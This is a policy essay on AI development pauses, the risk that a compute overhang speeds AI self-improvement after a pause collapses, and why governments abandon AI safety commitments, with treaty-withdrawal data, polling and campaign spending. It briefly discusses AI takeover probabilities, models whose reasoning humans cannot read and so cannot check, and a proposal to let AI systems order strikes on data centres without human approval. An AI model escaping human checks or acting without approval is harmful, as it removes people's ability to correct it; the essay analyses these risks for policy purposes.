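Forethought compares these chips to dry tinder in the path of a fire. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes AI improve itself about five times as fast. AI would therefore improve itself 25 times as fast as without the deal if Plan A collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040. A transition that would have taken a year might take two weeks after a collapse in 2033, or less than a day after one in 2040. With Gan's elasticity of one half, it would take about five weeks in 2033 or four days in 2040, which still leaves little time to notice that a model is behaving dangerously and stop.

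Unused algorithms would add to the danger. Under Plan A, researchers could publish new methods, but an international body would forbid companies from using the most dangerous ones. A country that left the deal could start using them at once. A later collapse would also leave more companies and countries with enough chips to race than a collapse in the first year would.

The strongest evidence against this view in Gan's model is the value of the safety research done during a pause. A year of it, at the usual 5% of compute, cuts the hazard from every later model to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been. Two years cut it to about 13%. In the simulations, both countries observe a pause of a set length and then restart with the accumulated chips:

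| Length of the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause, both race | 80% |
| 12 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 7% |
| 36 months | 2.3% |

The risk is lower when the restart comes later, but these figures depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to reach the second milestone also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If it does not, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79%. The figures also assume that both countries comply to the end and that safety research on today's models protects people from much more capable ones, though nobody has measured how well it does.

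A pause might help even if safety researchers learned nothing. In the companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a single developer that stops for 12 months at the start and learns nothing about safety. The chance of catastrophe still falls by 4.72 percentage points, because the developer later has more compute and spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the developer is by then waiting with a more dangerous model.

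This result depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed, so that doing the same work twice as fast doubles the danger per month but halves the number of months. That seems doubtful for a very fast restart. A developer that trains a new model every few days may have no time to test one before starting the next, which would make each step more dangerous. Gan acknowledges that an overhang is a concern again in that case, and notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom also lists one among the ways a pause can backfire.

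The disagreement depends partly on how dangerous AI would have been without a pause. Forethought points out that if an unrestrained race were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster race could hardly be worse. But if the risk were only 10% because a shortage of chips would have kept progress slow, a large compute overhang could remove the limit that made AI fairly safe. Someone who is only moderately worried about AI therefore has more reason to fear the collapse of a pause than someone who expects disaster anyway.

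### A worked estimate of the added risk

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives two figures that fit the formula for added risk. As an example, it supposes that full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40%. If governments had a 30% chance of abandoning the regulation, the possibility of abandonment would add:

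0.3 × (75% − 40%) = 10.5 percentage points

The overall risk would then be 50.5%. These figures are for regulation by the United States alone, not Plan A, and the 30% is an assumption. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could provide years more time than domestic rules. The risk with such an agreement might therefore be well below 40%, and losing the agreement would then raise it by more.

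The sum also ignores the safety knowledge and unused chips that would outlast the regulation. The hazard equation gives an idea of how much these matter:

| Effect of the abandoned measure on the later hazard | R(after) | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 10.5 points |
| Safety knowledge cuts it in half | 50% | 3 points |
| The overhang doubles it | 94% | 16 points |

The timing of a collapse matters for the same reason. Gan uses the same two figures to set the value of safety research, assuming that a 12-month pause followed by normal development would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. On that assumption, a pause that collapsed after a year would still leave the risk at 40%, but the world would lose whatever more a longer pause could have achieved.

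Finally, a single 30% figure doesn't show whether the chance of abandonment changes over time. If the response window shrinks as Gan expects, governments would be more likely to leave in the third year than in the first, and there would also be more chips to restart with by then.

### Limiting the overhang

Governments could reduce the overhang by limiting chip production as well as training, as the 2025 draft treaty would allow. Forethought leans towards this approach, in which governments would at first halt construction of chip factories and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that proved too dangerous, they could switch to building more chips. Switching the other way would be much harder, because governments would have to destroy chips that businesses had come to rely on.

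Limiting chips has two main disadvantages. Software leaks more easily than hardware, so a secret project could benefit from other people's progress. More efficient models might also reason in ways that humans can't read, which would make them harder to check. Forethought is not certain that limiting chips would be safer overall.

Plan A instead relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. If one country broke the deal, the other could cut off the violator's chips and destroy its data centres.

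Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. The American developers might already have copied their best models elsewhere. To prevent a quick recovery, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy. Forethought adds that "Presidents will change" and that public support for a pause may fade. A leader unsure about the danger might hesitate for a few days, which could be too long if AI was improving quickly.

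Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide to bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then start a war before anyone had time to question it.

### When ending a rule need not raise the risk

Domestic rules create a smaller compute overhang than a long international pause, because a country can't hold back for long while a rival advances. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Lawfare in August 2026 that he partly regretted that nothing important happens in Plan A before the deal with China. He now thinks domestic regulation should probably come first and would make a deal more likely.

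But in Gan's model some domestic rules make the world less safe while a rival is racing, so repealing them would reduce the risk:

| Rule in the leading country | Catastrophe from the leader's AI, ignoring the rival | Catastrophe from either country's AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% |
| A cap on the risk a developer may create each month | 65% | 97% |
| A ban on using the newest models for AI research | 68% | 87% |

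Both rules slow the leader mainly towards the end of the period, when models are most dangerous. This gives the rival time to catch up, and two countries with weak control over very capable AI are more dangerous than one. A rule that reserves most compute for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly. With 5% of compute left for capability research and 25% for safety, it reduces the overall risk to 41%.

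The AI Futures Project, which proposed versions of all three rules, prefers to slow down late, because more capable models could help with safety research. Gan's contrary result depends on assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the estimated risk is 99% with no rule, 99% with the monthly cap and 97% with the ban on new models, so repealing either rule would make almost no difference.

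## Why governments reverse course, and which commitments last

The added risk from a reversal depends partly on p, the chance that it happens. The cases so far differ in what ended each measure and how long it had lasted:

| Measure | Legal form | Trigger | Time from adoption to reversal | What survived | Restored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI safety order | Executive order | New president | 15 months | Testing centre, finished reports | Partly, as voluntary testing |
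| Pentagon agreement with Anthropic | Contract | Dispute over two limits on use | 7 months | Anthropic's limits | No |
| New York's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Bill passed by the legislature | Deal with the governor | 6 months | Safety frameworks, incident reports | No |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | EU regulation | Missing standards, complaints about cost | 2 years | Duties on the most capable models | Due in 2027 and 2028 |
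| Seoul plan for risk thresholds | Declaration | New host with a broader agenda | 9 months | Company safety frameworks | No |
| US-China AI talks under Biden | Informal understanding | New president | 14 months | Statement on nuclear weapons | Yes, in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | New president | Nearly 3 years | Iran's main limits, for 14 months | No |
| Nuclear test halt | Separate national statements | Untested designs, Berlin crisis | Nearly 3 years | Very little | Partly, by the 1963 treaty |
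| Naval treaties | Ratified treaties | Japan's objection to its quota | Nearly 13 years, to Japan's notice | Limits on ship size among three powers | No |
| ABM Treaty | Ratified treaty | US wish for missile defences | 30 years | Cuts in warheads | No |
| New START | Ratified treaty | Expiry, after Russia's suspension | Nearly 16 years | Very little | No |

The ratified treaties lasted between 13 and 30 years, and nothing else in the table lasted more than three. Ratification probably helps, but governments may also reserve treaties for promises they already expect to keep. The oldest AI measure in the table dates from 2023, so none of them could have lasted long.

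Only two of the six AI measures ended because a new president took office. The Trump administration abandoned its agreement with Anthropic seven months after signing it, and New York's legislature gave up its own ban.

The table can't show how often commitments fail, because it leaves out those still in force, such as California's SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk duties. Larger counts of treaties, international organisations and government programmes are more useful for estimating the failure rate.

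### How often governments drop commitments

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) counts 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, drawing mainly on the records of the UN and other international bodies. There were 32,021 ratifications in the same period, or about 21 for every withdrawal. The withdrawals were concentrated in a few agreements, since only 3.5% of the treaties concluded after 1945 had lost any member. Older treaties were more likely to have lost one, with the share reaching 14% among those concluded between 1945 and 1949.

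Not all of these exits were hostile. Some governments were leaving agreements that no longer served a purpose, and others had to leave an old treaty because they had ratified its replacement. But Helfer left out exit notices that states retracted before they took effect, and he had no record of informal threats to leave.

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) uses news reports and archives to identify 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. It covers formal organisations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. About 2% of countries left an organisation in any given year, according to Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization*, so the chance that a country would leave a particular organisation was much lower. States carried out only about a tenth of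 their threats to leave, and about half of those that left later returned.

The states most likely to leave international organizations were those whose preferences had moved away from the other members' and those that were losing power. A state that is losing power has a reason to threaten to leave early, while the other members still care whether it stays. Populism and nationalism did not consistently predict withdrawal. One exit rarely led to more, unless the state that left was powerful. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other countries followed within five years.

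The political scientists Berry, Burden and Howell tracked US federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 and found that changes in the party make-up of Congress strongly affected whether a programme lasted. According to a discussion published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, a programme in its first ten years had a 4% to 5% chance each year of changing or ending, including a 1% chance of ending. About 15% of programmes ended within 20 years, and those that survived their first decade were more likely to continue unchanged.

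At those rates, at least a third of programmes would change or end in their first ten years, and most of these would change rather than end. The AI laws fit this pattern so far, since legislators in New York and Brussels weakened or delayed rules without repealing whole laws. All of these laws are still in the period when programmes are most vulnerable.

### Why these rates may mislead for AI

These figures suggest that governments usually keep their commitments, but they probably understate the risk that governments would abandon a limit on advanced AI. The five older arms cases in the table all ended, yet neither international count includes any of them as an exit. Helfer's count omits them because the Iran deal and the test halt were not treaties, the ABM Treaty and New START had only two parties, and Japan left the naval treaties before the period he studied. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's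 count omits them because none of the five had an organisation of the kind they studied.

Both counts would also exclude a treaty between only the United States and China. Helfer notes that states leave bilateral treaties much more often than multilateral ones, and that a bilateral treaty ends when either party leaves.

Countries also give up little by staying in most treaties. Leaving the International Tropical Timber Organization, which was on the American exit list of January 2026, saves a country its membership fee. But a country might gain a military lead by leaving an agreement that limits AI training, and the temptation to leave would probably grow as AI became more capable.

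Even a low annual chance that a country will leave an agreement adds up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a limit has to last ten years and that the United States and China each have a 1% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that at least one of them leaves within the decade is 18%. If each has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, the chance over the decade rises to 64%.

The high rate of return also offers limited reassurance about AI, because rejoining a treaty would not undo what happened while a country was out. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, under Ronald Reagan, returned in 2003, left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave once more at the end of 2026. UNESCO still existed each time the country came back. *Rejoining Treaties*, a law review article, argues that a president can generally take the country back into a treaty based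 on the Senate's original vote, which would make returning to an AI treaty fairly quick. But by then other countries might have trained models that the treaty forbade.

Domestic programmes are also an imperfect comparison, because many of them pay people who will defend them, as farmers defend a farm subsidy. Nobody can identify the people a safety test has saved, while the companies that pay for the test know exactly what it costs them.

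Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states were no more likely to leave organisations with strong enforcement powers than those with weak ones. Strict inspections might therefore not drive members out of an AI agreement by themselves.

### Fear of China and campaign money

A government that believes AI is dangerous may still drop a safety rule because it fears that China will not follow a similar one. Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) reported that Trump argued in September 2026 that the United States had to beat China in AI. This argument is most persuasive when a rival is catching up, which is also when a pause is hardest to keep in Gan's model. But an agreement that binds both countries can ease the fear, and concern about hacking by criminals helped bring Washington and Beijing back to talks. Fear of China is therefore a stronger reason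 to drop a rule that binds only American developers than to leave a treaty that China is keeping.

Industry lobbying is harder to measure, but campaign spending is public. Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million of AI money on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. (The widely quoted figure of $250 million includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry.)

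The AI money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, who signed the September safety accord for OpenAI, is also among Leading the Future's largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

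Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters rejected AI safety. But the spending against Bores may well deter state legislators from sponsoring similar laws.

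In November, Darline Graham, a Republican whose opponent had called her "Data Center Darline", lost a Senate election in South Carolina despite $4.8 million of support from Leading the Future, the most it spent on a competitive race. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, though their reasons may have had more to do with electricity and land than with catastrophic risk. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by the crypto and AI industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning.

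These losses don't prove that the money was useless. It was a bad year for Republicans generally, and most of the Republicans supported by either AI network lost. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) describes how crypto groups also spend on safe seats, to reward loyal politicians and claim a high success rate. White thinks much of the crypto groups' influence in Congress comes from politicians' fear of them, which the results have reduced. AI groups may face a similar problem. Shortly before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI groups were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

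### Whether AI safety has become partisan

A measure is more likely to survive a change of government if the new government's voters support it. Polls from autumn 2026 suggest that most Republican voters support AI safety in general terms. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, and *Trump and AI* (2026) is an online poll of 1,007 likely voters.

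| Position | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | Not given | 54% | Labow |
| The US needs more regulation of AI | 74% | 56% | 61% | Navigator Research |
| Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 77% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 15% | 40% | *Trump and AI* |

Democratic and Republican voters differ much more about Trump's record on AI than about safety. In the AP-NORC survey, similar shares of each party gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, the question closest to catastrophic risk. They differed more on competition with other countries, so AI safety may most easily become partisan through the argument about China. Among Republicans, 42% were unsure about Trump's handling of AI, and many of them could presumably still follow their party's leaders in either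 direction.

Neither party has clearly won the public's trust on AI. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 42% of voters trusted Democrats more on the issue and 29% trusted Republicans more. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also gave Democrats a large advantage. But *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll that gave Republicans a small advantage. In the AP-NORC survey, the largest group, 39%, trusted neither party.

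Politicians, too, sometimes agree on AI policy across party lines. Almost every senator voted to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, and a Republican and a Democrat co-wrote the main House draft of 2026. The sharpest division is between the White House and much of the public. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, July 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test for developers, neither of which the administration has proposed.

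Broad public support may not protect a safety measure if few people base their vote on it. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but still rank it below inflation and the economy. A government can therefore reverse a popular safety rule without losing many votes, at least until something goes wrong.

### Possible remedies and their costs

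Congress could write an executive order's duties into a statute, which a new president cannot revoke alone. But Congress has passed none of the frontier AI bills of 2026, and a government that waits for a statute may have no rule in the meantime. A statute also takes longer to correct than an order, and it protects much better against repeal than against an indifferent government that does not enforce it.

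A statute would be more likely to survive an election if it had sponsors from both parties. Berry, Burden and Howell's results suggest that a change in the majority matters less if the new majority also helped write the law. Winning support from both parties usually requires a weaker or narrower law, or a concession such as the override of state laws in the bipartisan House draft. The compromise can still be worthwhile if it keeps the duties that address catastrophe, such as testing whether AI models can help with biological weapons.

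Independent funding would help a testing centre that politicians neglect. Congress could, for example, charge frontier developers a fee that goes directly to the federal testing centre. But the centre would then depend on the companies it tests, and legislators would lose some control over its spending.

Funding an agency outside the annual budget also gives it little protection against a hostile director. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices banks and lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve. In February 2025 its acting director, a Trump appointee, declined to ask for the next instalment.

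Other states can also carry on without the one that leaves. In an earlier study, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubted that withdrawals were generally linked to an organisation's collapse. They later wrote that the exit of an economically powerful state can help an organisation survive, while the exit of a founding member can hasten its end. The United States would probably be both a powerful member and a founding member of an AI treaty, so these findings give little guidance on what its exit would do.

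When a state withdraws, the remaining states sometimes agree more easily. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the American exit from the World Health Organization may have made it easier for the other members to agree on a pandemic treaty, though one with less money and expertise behind it.

Some AI safety measures would survive a country's withdrawal better than others. The EU and California can keep their rules for frontier developers after a reversal in Washington because the companies want to do business in both places. Shared testing and incident reports would also remain useful with one country missing. A pause on training would not survive in the same way. If the United States left, the remaining members would bear the disadvantages of stopping while the leading developers carried on. European governments faced a similar problem with the Iran deal, whose benefits they could not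 preserve without American cooperation.

Outside auditors could keep checking companies when government testers lose access or stop publishing. Their work might also be more credible, since Navigator Research found that Americans most trust independent experts outside government and industry to regulate AI. But an auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient, and if no law requires the audit, the company can drop the auditor after an unwelcome finding. Auditors also need sensitive information about the models, which gives spies another target. A law could reduce the first two problems by requiring audits and letting someone other than the company choose the auditor, but a government could repeal it.

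Presenting AI safety as a matter of national security has already helped some measures survive governments that distrust regulation. The British institute continued its research under a new name, and the Trump administration revived government testing because of concerns about hacking. But this framing also encourages secrecy and a focus on foreign enemies rather than on loss of control. The Pentagon also cited security in opposing Anthropic's limits. If officials come to see AI mainly as a contest with China, they could use the same argument to justify removing any rule that slows American developers.

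### The objection to locking a policy in

All of these remedies except perhaps the last make it harder for a later government to change course, which is an advantage only if the original policy was right. The June 2026 order's test for which models to cover was in some ways better than the one in Biden's order. If Congress had put the older test in a law that was very hard to amend, the improvement might have come much later. Helfer also suggests that states may leave older treaties more often because those treaties are outdated, and warns that very strict limits on exit can lead to widespread violations if complying becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

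A policy that survives every election is also open to a democratic objection, because it gives the people who wrote it power over voters who never agreed to it. Trump's platform promised to revoke Biden's order, and his voters could reasonably expect him to do it.

Supporters of entrenchment can reply that a catastrophe would permanently take away far more choices. That argument is serious, but anyone convinced that the other side's policy is disastrous can make it too. Kratsios warned that safety controls could lead to tyranny, and someone who believed him could use the same reasoning to entrench a ban on AI regulation. The House moved toward such a ban in 2025 when it passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

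A law could protect the basic procedure for overseeing AI while leaving the details easier to change. It could require developers to report dangerous capabilities, let an expert body update the tests, and delay any repeal for six months after a public announcement. A new government could still repeal the law, but legislators, companies and other countries would have time to respond. The government could also weaken the expert body through political appointments. And the delay would apply to bad rules too, which matters when developers release new models several times a year.
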